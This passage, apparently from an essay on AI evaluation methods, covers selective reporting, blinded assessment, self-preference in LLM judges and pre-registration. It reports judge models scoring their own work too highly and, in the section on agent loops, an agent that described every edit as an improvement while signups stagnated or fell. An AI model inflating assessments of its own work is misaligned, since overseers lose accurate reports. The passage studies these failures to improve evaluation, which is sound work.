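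This case shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. It is not evidence of bias, because METR is an outside evaluator that applied its usual rule and published the alternatives. But a developer who saw these three numbers before choosing a rule would be under great pressure to believe the arguments for the number they preferred.

### Thresholds and repeated tries

The choice of pass mark can determine which of two agents looks better. Suppose agent A has process scores between 0.61 and 0.64 on every run, while agent B scores about 0.75 on half its runs and 0.50 on the rest. With a pass mark of 0.60, A passes every run and B passes half. At 0.65, A passes none and B still passes half. ClawTrack's designers had a sensible reason for using 0.60 and 0.65 for different purposes, but a team that has already seen the scores can find a sensible reason for choosing either one.

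Trying several rules also increases the chance of a false success, meaning a result that favours the new version when the two versions are equally good. Suppose the team could average the scores over turns, use either pass mark, leave out the runs that hit the time limit, or take the best of several attempts. If each of these five rules has a 5% chance of a false success, and the rules are independent, the chance that at least one of them produces a false success is

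1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23%. Real scoring rules are not independent, because the team applies them to the same runs. If the five results have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the chance is about 12%. If they always agree, it stays at 5%. Correlation therefore reduces the problem, but even 12% is more than twice the error rate that the team would report.

This can happen even if the team doesn't calculate all five results. It may look at the averages, find nothing, remember that the time limits were a known problem, and leave out the runs they affected. If the averages had looked good, it would have stopped there. Each step seems like ordinary care, and the team will honestly report that it used one rule.

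Yan and colleagues made such a choice when they picked their process score after a pilot. But they also reported the result for the alternative, so readers can check how much the choice mattered.

### What the public gets to see

Even a neutral scorer can't prevent a developer from publishing only its best results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

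Some of the advantage from this practice is chance. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, though the actual versions presumably differed in quality. Trying many versions and releasing the best is fine, but publishing the score used to choose the winner introduces a bias. A second round of votes on the chosen version would give a fair score.

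In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) discuss another report about the same family of models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, each published score may have been accurate, but no single model achieved all of them.

Readers may also not know who has a stake in a test's results. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics built by the research organisation Epoch AI, and then cited the results of its o3 model on the test. The two organisations kept the arrangement secret until the o3 announcement, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft conclude that such behaviour defeats the purpose of evaluation. That is too strong a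 judgement of the scores, since OpenAI could have paid for the test without training on it. But until the arrangement became public, readers had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

### Assessors who know the treatment

In some medical trials, two assessors judged the same patients: one who knew which treatment each patient had received, and a blinded assessor who did not. Comparing their judgements directly measures how far a scorer's expectations can shift a result. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no, and most required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

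They compared the assessors using odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group. Suppose a blinded assessor records failure in 40 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 controls:

(40/60) / (50/50) ≈ 0.67

An unblinded assessor agrees about the controls but records only 30 failures among the treated patients:

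(30/70) / (50/50) ≈ 0.43

The second figure is 0.64 times the first, so the treatment looks better to the assessor who knows who received it. The average ratio in the 21 trials was also 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96).

In the example, the unblinded assessor changed the verdict on 10 of 200 patients, or 5%. In the actual trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded assessors' estimates. That is the same share as the six runs in 200 in the example of ambiguous runs. In the 12 trials with suitable data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues stress that high agreement can coexist with substantial bias, because the bias depends on whether the disagreements lean in one direction. A team that reports high agreement between its own scores and an outsider's should therefore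 also report which agent benefited from the disagreements.

The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded assessors in both groups, 18% fewer among controls and 35% fewer among treated patients. The results varied widely between trials. The unblinded assessor's estimate was more favourable to the treatment in 15 of the 21 trials, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average to correct any particular trial.

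They also rated how closely each unblinded assessor was involved in the trial, as a rough guide to how much the assessor wanted the treatment to succeed. Involvement had no clear relation to the size of the bias. With only 21 trials, they could easily have missed one, but the study does not support the idea that designers are more biased than other scorers who know which agent they are scoring.

Later research suggests a smaller average effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, 2020) compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. For outcomes that required judgement, there was almost no difference on average (ratio 1.01, interval 0.86 to 1.18).

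Comparing different trials is less reliable than comparing two assessments of the same patients, because the trials may differ in other ways that hide an effect. But one known difference should have made the effect look larger. Trials with blinded assessors were also more likely to conceal the next treatment assignment from the staff who enrolled patients, and poor concealment tends to inflate results. The finding is therefore hard to dismiss, although Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding until someone repeats the study.

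Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies. Three of these, covering 83 trials, compared assessors within the same trials and together gave a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), which is probably the best available estimate. In the example above, that ratio would mean about 4 changed verdicts among the 100 treated patients instead of 10. An effect of that size would rarely make a useless treatment look impressive, but it could decide a close comparison, and comparisons between successive versions of an agent are often close.

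Process scores are usually points on a scale rather than yes-or-no verdicts. For outcomes measured on a scale, the review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites a study in which unblinded assessment made treatments look better by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.40). If process scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, a bias of that size would raise them by about 0.03. The same review found no average effect in studies that mixed outcomes requiring judgement with objective ones such as death. This fits the idea that the bias occurs only when scoring involves judgement. Applying a rubric involves judgement, while counting failed tool calls with a program does not, although a team can still choose which runs the program counts.

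These trials involved doctors and patients, and the effect could be larger or smaller for people who score agents. A team could easily measure it by giving two groups of scorers the same trajectories and telling only one group which version is new.

### Sponsored drug studies

A drug company that pays for a study can influence much more than how patients are assessed. A Medical Xpress report (2017) on research into industry funding lists the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. A test's designers can influence a score at much the same points.

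*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review by the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that summarises medical evidence. It drew on 75 papers to compare drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. Lundh and colleagues calculated that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If half of the other studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

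The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (0.83 times as often, interval 0.70 to 0.98, six papers). An AI report would have a comparable fault if its headline were about more careful agents but its table showed only a 2-point gain on one kind of task.

Lundh and colleagues infer an industry bias that standard checks of study quality can't explain. At least part of the difference in results may have an innocent explanation, which is that companies choose to test the products they have most reason to believe in. A developer that publishes results mainly for its best agents would produce the same pattern. But if the standard checks don't account for the difference, a careful scoring procedure may not remove it either, because a sponsor can choose a question that is likely to favor its product and then have the results assessed with complete fairness.

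### When organisations report different scores

For AI systems, the obvious way to look for such effects is to compare the developer's figures with someone else's, but this is seldom possible. The June 2026 *Evaluation Cards* audit covered 49,865 model-benchmark pairings, and only about 900 (1.8%) had results from more than one party.

Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same model's score on the same metric. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the audit's threshold of 5%. The share drops to 7.2% when they count all pairings with more than one reporting party, probably because in most of those pairings no two organisations reported the same metric.

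Much of the disagreement may have nothing to do with anyone's stake in the results. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Reuel and colleagues think different set-ups are the likely cause. On another benchmark, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% in one report and 61.8% in another, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the reports may not concern the same model. Reuel and colleagues also warn that their software may sometimes treat two different benchmarks as one.

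The threshold doesn't account for chance either. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs with identical settings will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. The disagreements also don't show whether the organisation with a stake in the result got the higher number.

Better documentation would help separate these causes, but 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the evaluation. In the 180 pairings where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers had filled in none. The audit is therefore strong evidence that readers can't check most scores, but it only weakly supports the claim that developers inflate them.

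### The case for designers as scorers

Designers often know best what a score is supposed to mean. The people who wrote a verification rubric can tell whether an unusual check meets the standard or gets around it. An outsider with only the written rubric may mark a valid approach as a failure, which can distort a score as much as favouritism.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues add practical reasons for involving AI companies. Much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector, and a company can develop tests of its own models at relatively low cost. Some tests require repeated work with one model to bring out what it can do, and outsiders may not have enough access to do that work. Interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built, so design and scoring are hard to separate completely.

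Thurnherr and colleagues don't think this removes the conflict of interest. The danger depends partly on how serious the risk under test is and on whether outsiders can verify the result. They also note that handing the scoring to another organisation doesn't automatically solve the problem, because an outside evaluator that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to keep them happy.

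The argument that designers should score the results because they know the test best is strongest when an item is faulty. The designers of a browser test would immediately see that a rule shouldn't reject a correct answer for being a full sentence. But even a team that knows how to repair faulty items can make the score less accurate if it looks for faults mainly where its own agent failed.

Suppose an agent really completes 60 of 100 tasks. The automatic grader wrongly rejects 10 of its good results and wrongly accepts 10 of its bad ones, so the errors cancel out and the reported score is 60. The team examines all 40 reported failures, finds the 10 good results among them and corrects the grader. It has no particular reason to examine the reported passes, so the 10 bad results among them still count as good. The reported score rises to 70, which is 10 points too high even though every correction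 was right. To avoid this, the team would have to examine its agent's passes as closely as its failures.

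## Can an AI model fairly score its own work?

A language model has no salary or product that depends on a test result, but it can still score its own work too highly. Researchers call this self-preference. They usually measure it by showing a judge model two answers to the same question, one of which the judge wrote. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use this definition:

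self-preference = (how often the judge prefers its own answer) − (how often its own answer is better)

If the judge prefers its own answer in 60% of comparisons and that answer is better in 50%, its self-preference is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

The second term is included because a judge should prefer its own answer when that answer is better. A strong model whose answers beat a weak model's 90% of the time should prefer its own answers 90% of the time, which gives a self-preference of zero. Some early studies measured only the first term, which could make good judgement look like bias.

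Even with the second term, another explanation is possible. Suppose the 60% comes from 100 comparisons, and the judge chose its own answer in 45 of the 50 where that answer was better and in 15 of the 50 where it was worse. The difference of 10 is the 15 undeserved wins minus the 5 deserved wins it missed. But the undeserved wins all come from questions the judge answered worse, and a model that can't solve a problem may not recognise the right solution either, so it may have chosen its own wrong answer by guessing.

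Roytburg and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own answers. Where the judge's answer was worse than the alternative, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and had the judge choose again. If a judge picks its own worse answers 30% of the time and other models' worse answers 27% of the time, only 3 of those 30 percentage points are self-preference.

They applied the test to experiments from four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. This description of the 89.6% comes from the paper's introduction, but the abstract applies the figure to the results that remained significant. The figures for individual models support the introduction. On a reading test, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B chose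 its own bad answers 33.5% of the time but chose other models' bad answers even more often.

Some self-preference remained, and in one model family, Qwen2.5, it grew with model size. On a set of open-ended requests, models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess preference for their own bad answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. A better judge may therefore favour its own answers more, even if it guesses less often.

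Guesswork is also a smaller problem in a contest than in self-scoring. A judge that passes every contestant's wrong answers to hard questions inflates their scores, but it doesn't favour itself. When a model scores only its own work, the evaluator sees one inflated score and has no others to compare it with.

### Equal answers and objective criteria

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Yang and colleagues then measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such pairs. They subtracted a baseline that left out the judge's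 own answers, to remove general habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

One study found that more capable models were often no less biased toward their own answers, and sometimes more so. But some of the answers labeled equal were probably not equal. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal, and human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels for 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample. A strong model that noticed its own answer was better and chose it would look biased.

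GPT-4.1 showed little sign of self-preference when Gritta and colleagues had it apply a checklist of factual yes-or-no questions to its own runs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether self-preference disappears with such questions, using twelve models and criteria that a program can check. One set of criteria came from 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other came from 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, each of which became a criterion that the judge had to mark as met or not met.

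Their measure uses only criteria that an answer fails. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes failures from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, while a judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of the others' has a ratio of 1.5.

On the simple instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but most were close to 1 and few were clearly distinguishable from it. On the programming tests, some judges had much larger ratios. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from the same company, had 5.97, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.78. Four judges stayed close to 1 or below it.

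GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is, because this judge was right about 97% of the programming criteria. When a judge makes so few mistakes, a few extra ones about its own work can produce a large ratio. The ratio also compares different failures, and the tests that GPT-5 fails are likely to be hard ones, on which any judge might make mistakes. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but the ratio of 20 isn't adjusted for either. The experiment does show that precise criteria don't guarantee a fair judge, particularly if the judge has to work out what a program would do without running it.

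Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking when the criteria are less objective. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat with criteria written by people, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five judges did. Self-preference affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than criteria about accuracy. However, the two Llama models wrongly passed their own failures less often than other models' failures.

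### The same medical answer before eight judges

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models each answer 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the difference is 2 places in that model's favour.

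| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Places gained from its own judge | Rivals it ranked below itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
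| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The last column would be a poor measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly every rival, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest. The Qwen models usually ranked themselves near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges ranked them.

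Part of the 1.22-place difference comes from the other judges' self-preference, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes other answers down. If every judge moved its own answer up by k places, the measured difference would be k + k/7, so a difference of 1.22 corresponds to a k of about 1.07, which is a small correction.

More seriously, the measure can't show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol may have detected merits in its answers that the other judges missed. But the eight judges can't all be right, because eight answers to one question can't all deserve a higher rank than the other judges give them. Ansari and colleagues published before finishing their review by physicians, so it is also unknown which judge comes closest to expert opinion.

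GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It was probably a strict judge overall but less strict with its own answers. Process scores are raw scores, so evaluators checking them for self-preference need to compare the scores each judge gives its own runs with the scores it gives other models' runs.

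The effect was smaller in 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, where judges moved their own conversations up by 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how many turns they saw. It did not clearly grow with conversation length. This experiment is the closest of these to judging an agent's trajectory, although the simulated doctors had no tools.

### Length, familiarity and recognition

Answer length affects scores, but it does not consistently explain self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places. But a preference for long answers that all judges share can't explain why two judges disagree about the same answer. Length could explain that disagreement if models that write long answers also reward length more than other judges do. Self-preference should then be stronger on a model's longer answers. It was stronger in the consultations,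 but on the single questions it was weaker by 0.54 of a place for each doubling.

Familiarity fits the results better. A judge may favour text it would have been likely to write, even without knowing who wrote it. Ansari and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges rated such text higher than people did. A model may also apply the same standard of a good answer when it writes and when it judges.

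In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. Their choices still differed enough that a simple program could identify which model had made them in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

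The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average than the rest. Chae and colleagues left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, which is effectively zero. Individual judges still varied considerably, with some favouring their own selections and others marking them down.

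This result fits the familiarity explanation, because the bias disappeared along with the models' own wording. It isn't proof, since choosing story ingredients differs from answering medical questions in many other ways. A direct test would change how familiar a text is while keeping everything else the same, and none of these experiments did that.

Another theory is that judges favour their own work because they recognise it. Chae and colleagues describe earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But when Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 of a place. If recognition were the main cause, naming the model should have increased self-preference.

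AI judges give higher scores to work they are told is their own. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally when it didn't know the source. They then told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with the blind scores, the "own" label raised scores and the "another language model" label lowered them.

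The two findings about labels can be reconciled, because a model that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" above an answer doesn't necessarily know that this is its own name, whereas "your own selection" makes it clear that the work is its own. Believing that the work is its own can therefore bias a judge, but a judge can also be biased without this belief. A model that scores its work at the end of the same session is exposed to both effects, because the session shows that it did the work.

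### Agents that report progress

In these experiments, the judge could read everything it had to assess, but an agent that assesses its own progress often can't see the result that matters. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested an agent that was told to increase signups on a web page. A program simulated the visitors and counted signups, but the agent couldn't see the count. In each cycle, the agent edited the page, and an evaluator accepted or reversed the edit.

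The experiment compared three evaluators, each in three runs of six cycles. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the page, the edit and its own earlier verdicts. It was told to be critical and to reject by default. The third accepted an edit only if the simulator's count had gone up.

| Evaluator | Harmful or useless edits accepted | Improvements accepted | Signups at the end |
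|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| Stronger model as judge | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The page started with 33.3 signups on average. In all 54 cycles the agent claimed its edit was an improvement, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. In one run, it raised signups from 33 to 104 in three cycles by removing steps from the form and rewriting the page. It then added customer praise and another email field. These additions sounded sensible but reduced signups to 91. The evaluator that relied on the agent's report accepted all six edits.

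The first row is weaker evidence about self-assessment than it seems, because its evaluator accepted any real edit that came with a reason, and nobody asked the agent to examine its edit critically. An agent that has just tried to improve a page will naturally describe the edit as an improvement. The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the evaluator and the researchers used the same count.

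The second row is more informative. The judge was a different model, so it was not scoring its own work, yet it accepted 40% of the bad edits and rejected more than a third of the good ones because it lacked information. It could detect that an edit made the page longer, but not how much the simulated visitors disliked long pages. Park and Choi then gave the agent a task with requirements that anyone could check by reading the page, such as a form with exactly three steps. On that task the same judge made no mistakes, although half of the edits accepted on the agent's own report were useless.

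Using the external count also changed the runs' final results, because the evaluator reversed harmful edits before they could accumulate. The agent did almost as well (110.0 signups) when it was told only whether its edit had passed, without the number used to judge it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the external count to decide which edits to keep, rather than from giving the agent more information.

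The study is a small pilot with one agent model, and the researchers designed the visitors' reactions themselves. They began it after watching a real web service run an agent for about six weeks. In its self-assessments, the agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and traffic stayed at zero or flat. This is only one case, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside the simulator.

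An external record can also reward the wrong thing. When the agent removed the step in which users confirm their email address, the count rose, and the third evaluator would accept such an edit. The judge rejected it because it would bring in unverified signups, and rejecting it may well be the better decision for a real business.

### A judge that is also a contestant

ClawTrack's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also wrote most of the benchmark's rubrics and was one of the models tested. In the main table, which covers the 229 tasks without images or video, it had the highest process score at 0.670, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.660 and GPT-5.5 at 0.637.

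The model may have deserved first place. It had the second-highest average task score, and it passed all three attempts on more tasks than any other model. On the 91 tasks with images or video, the same judge scored GPT-5.5 higher, 0.617 to 0.602. But modest self-preference could produce a lead of 0.010 or 0.033, so it matters whether the published checks rule that out.

Wu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.81 between four judges, which shows that the judges broadly agree on which runs went well. This is weak evidence about self-preference, because a correlation hardly changes when a judge gives one model a bonus. Suppose two judges agree perfectly on runs by 20 models, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in the scores, and one judge then adds 0.04 to the score of every run by a single model. That bonus is larger than Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, but it would lower the correlation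 only from 1 to about 0.998.

All four judges (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were also contestants. If the trajectories they rescored include runs by all four, a table of each judge's average score for each contestant would show whether any judge favoured itself. Wu and colleagues published only the correlations, not these averages.

Even that table could not show whether the rubrics favour Claude, because all four judges used the same ones. If Claude's rubrics describe good work as work like its own, every judge that follows them will favour Claude. The human corrections to the rubrics reduce this risk but may not remove a preference that sounds reasonable. The 40 tasks with rubrics written by people would provide a useful comparison. If Claude's lead is similar on those tasks, writing the other rubrics probably didn't help it much.

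The comparison with human scorers doesn't settle the matter either, because it includes too few turns to show whether Claude's errors are the same for its own runs as for other models'. Its 50 turns would be only two or three per model if spread evenly across the roughly 20 contestants.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, raises a similar problem because the company's own models made the ratings. Unlike a contest, an index of one company's own work has no rival models whose scores could reveal favouritism. The direction of any bias is also hard to guess, since a model might give AI too much or too little credit for a piece of research.

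For an index, the trend may matter more than the level. If the same model rates every period and is equally generous each time, the level will be too high but the trend will be roughly right. If newer models take over the rating, part of any rise could come from the change of judge. Having one judge re-rate both old and new work would show how large that part is.

### What reduces the bias

The obvious first step is to use a judge from another company, which removes the judge's preference for its own text. The models being compared should also include no close relatives of the judge. Ansari and colleagues found that judges moved answers from their own family up by an average of 1.27 places, although this average includes the judge's own answers. Pombal and colleagues point out that many models probably share training data or learned from one another's outputs, so a judge from another company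 may still be partly related to the models it scores.

Panels dilute the bias of any one judge. With eight judges, a model's vote on its own work makes up one eighth of its average, so GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference of 2.94 places improves its average rank by about 0.37, which can still decide a close contest. Without self-votes, Sol's average rank in Ansari and colleagues' study would have been about 4.67 instead of 4.30, and Claude Sonnet 5's about 4.47 instead of 4.39, putting Sonnet in fourth place ahead of Sol. Even when every model votes on its own work, the result is unfair because some favour themselves much more than others. A panel should exclude each model's votes on its own work, and preferably its relatives' votes on that work too.

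Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five models from different families that decided by majority vote. The panel reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as its individual members. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families, so adding weak judges for balance may do little good. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also helped, they found, but this calls for caution because judges may disagree most on the hardest parts of a task.

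Hiding authorship takes almost no effort and prevents the effect that Chae and colleagues found. For an agent, this means scoring the run in a fresh session, with statements such as "I have now completed the task" attributed to an unnamed agent. The style of the work will still be visible, and the medical judges favoured their own answers even without names. More careful scoring also helps only partly. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time. In the medical study, removing the rubric made almost no difference (1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions).

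External records are the strongest remedy where they exist, because a judge's taste in writing doesn't affect them. But a record can't show whether a search was sensible or a conclusion followed from the evidence.

For those questions, evaluators can compare the judge's scores with human scores on a sample of runs. The sample has to be large enough to compare the judge's errors on its own runs with its errors on other models' runs. If the gaps between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, about 175 runs from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.03. The human scorers shouldn't know which model produced a run, and evaluators should choose the runs at random instead of picking those that look wrong.

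People can check only what they can judge themselves. A sample of human scores can show that a judge favours its own runs, but people who read the same trajectory may share the judge's mistakes about what will work in use. Park and Choi cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the measured result or made it worse.

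## How much do criteria fixed in advance help?

A fair judge doesn't prevent bias if the team chooses the scoring rule after seeing the scores. Pre-registration removes that choice by having the team file a time-stamped copy of its hypotheses, scoring rules and decision criteria before anyone sees the results. In the earlier example of five scoring rules, naming one rule in advance would cut the chance of a false success from as much as 23% to 5%.

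AI researchers have unusually wide freedom to choose among experimental set-ups because trying another is quick and inexpensive. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that psychologists have to recruit and pay people for each new version of an experiment, while another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested how much this matters with a simulated study of anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on a number one has just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Depending on the combination chosen, a researcher could have reported that models anchor as people do, don't anchor at all, or do the opposite.

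### What the plan must fix

Suppose a team wants to know whether the new version of its bookkeeping agent checks its work more often than the old version. Its plan could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quality measured | Verification: whether the agent checks its figures against a source it has not yet used |
| Tasks | 400 tasks drawn at random from last quarter's requests, none of which either version has attempted |
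| Rubric and weights | Verification rubric, third edition; one score from 0 to 1 per run; no other dimension counts |
| Judge | A named version of another company's model, with the attached prompt; it sees the task, the agent's actions and the tool responses, but not which version ran or whether the result was correct |
| Exclusions | Only runs that a logged server fault stopped; the team repeats these once, then drops the task for both versions; a run that reaches the time limit counts as a fail |
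| Ambiguous cases | If the judge gives no valid score, two people who don't know the version score the run, and the lower score counts |
| Sample size | 400 runs per version, with no early stopping |
| Threshold | A run passes at 0.60 |
| Success | The new version's pass rate is higher, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero |
| Failure | Any other result; the team reports that it found no improvement |

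The plan should describe the judge in the most detail. Vaccaro recommends registering the exact version of every model and the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can change the results. The plan should also cover refusals, disagreements between judges, and the history of pilot runs. A team that tried fifteen prompts before choosing one may have chosen the prompt that favoured its agent, even if it acted in good faith.

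With 400 runs per version, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 60%. Claims about rare faults need a different calculation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many trials without a harmful output would support a claim of safety. A model that produces harmful output in 1% of trials still has about a 5% chance of producing none in 299 trials. By the same arithmetic, if an agent skips a required check in 1% of runs, a test of only 50 runs has about a 61% chance of missing the fault. The team should therefore do this calculation before deciding what to claim.

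The last row of the plan is easy to leave out. Without it, a team that finds a rise of 3 points can call the result promising, and no result will count against the new version.

### Time stamps, hashes and logged changes

The simplest way to register a plan is to upload it to a public repository that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework. Researchers can keep the plan private there until they publish. If the plan contains secret test tasks, the team can publish a hash of the file instead. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. When the team later releases the file, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the plan has not changed.

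Readers can use the hash only once they have the file. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four registered studies of a language model, prints the hash of one study's frozen plan, but the repository that holds the plan is not yet public. For now, readers have a summary of the plan, which they can check against the original when the repository opens.

Software can automate these steps. The developer of one such tool, PRML, describes it in a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects. The evaluator fills in nine fields before the run, the tool hashes them, and an independent service adds a signed timestamp. The developer says this proves the criteria were set before the run but does not prove the result is correct. PRML also has no standard way yet to link the registered criteria to the run that tested them.

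That leaves two ways to cheat. A team could run the evaluation first and then register a plan that fits the results. It could also register ten plans with different thresholds and reveal only the one that worked. A registry that shows how many plans each team has filed would expose the second trick but not the first.

Honest teams also have to change their plans sometimes. A useful record of a change gives its date, the reason for it, whether anyone had seen results by then, and what the result would have been under the original rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for much of this when evaluators refine a protocol or rubric, including how each change affected the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of what happens when a judge model's version changes, lists all its tests and marks which were planned, which failed, and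 where the plan was amended.

*Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent choices before making them, shows how to handle a failed test. The researchers ran their registered test once, on 293 pairs of cases, and it missed the thresholds they had fixed in advance. They then explored other data and found a more promising pattern. They present this pattern as a new hypothesis that would need its own study and fresh test data, and they don't count it as a success for the original study.

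### PREP-Eval's six phases

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, build registration into a complete procedure for evaluating AI systems. They aim it mainly at small and medium-sized teams without an established routine. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states why it is doing the evaluation, what system it will test and what a successful evaluation would look like.
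2. **Evaluation design.** It compares the available methods, chooses one, justifies the choice and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** It writes the plan, circulates it for comment and registers it.
4. **Data collection.** It tries the procedure on a small sample, collects the full data and cleans them.
5. **Data analysis.** It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks how robust the results are.
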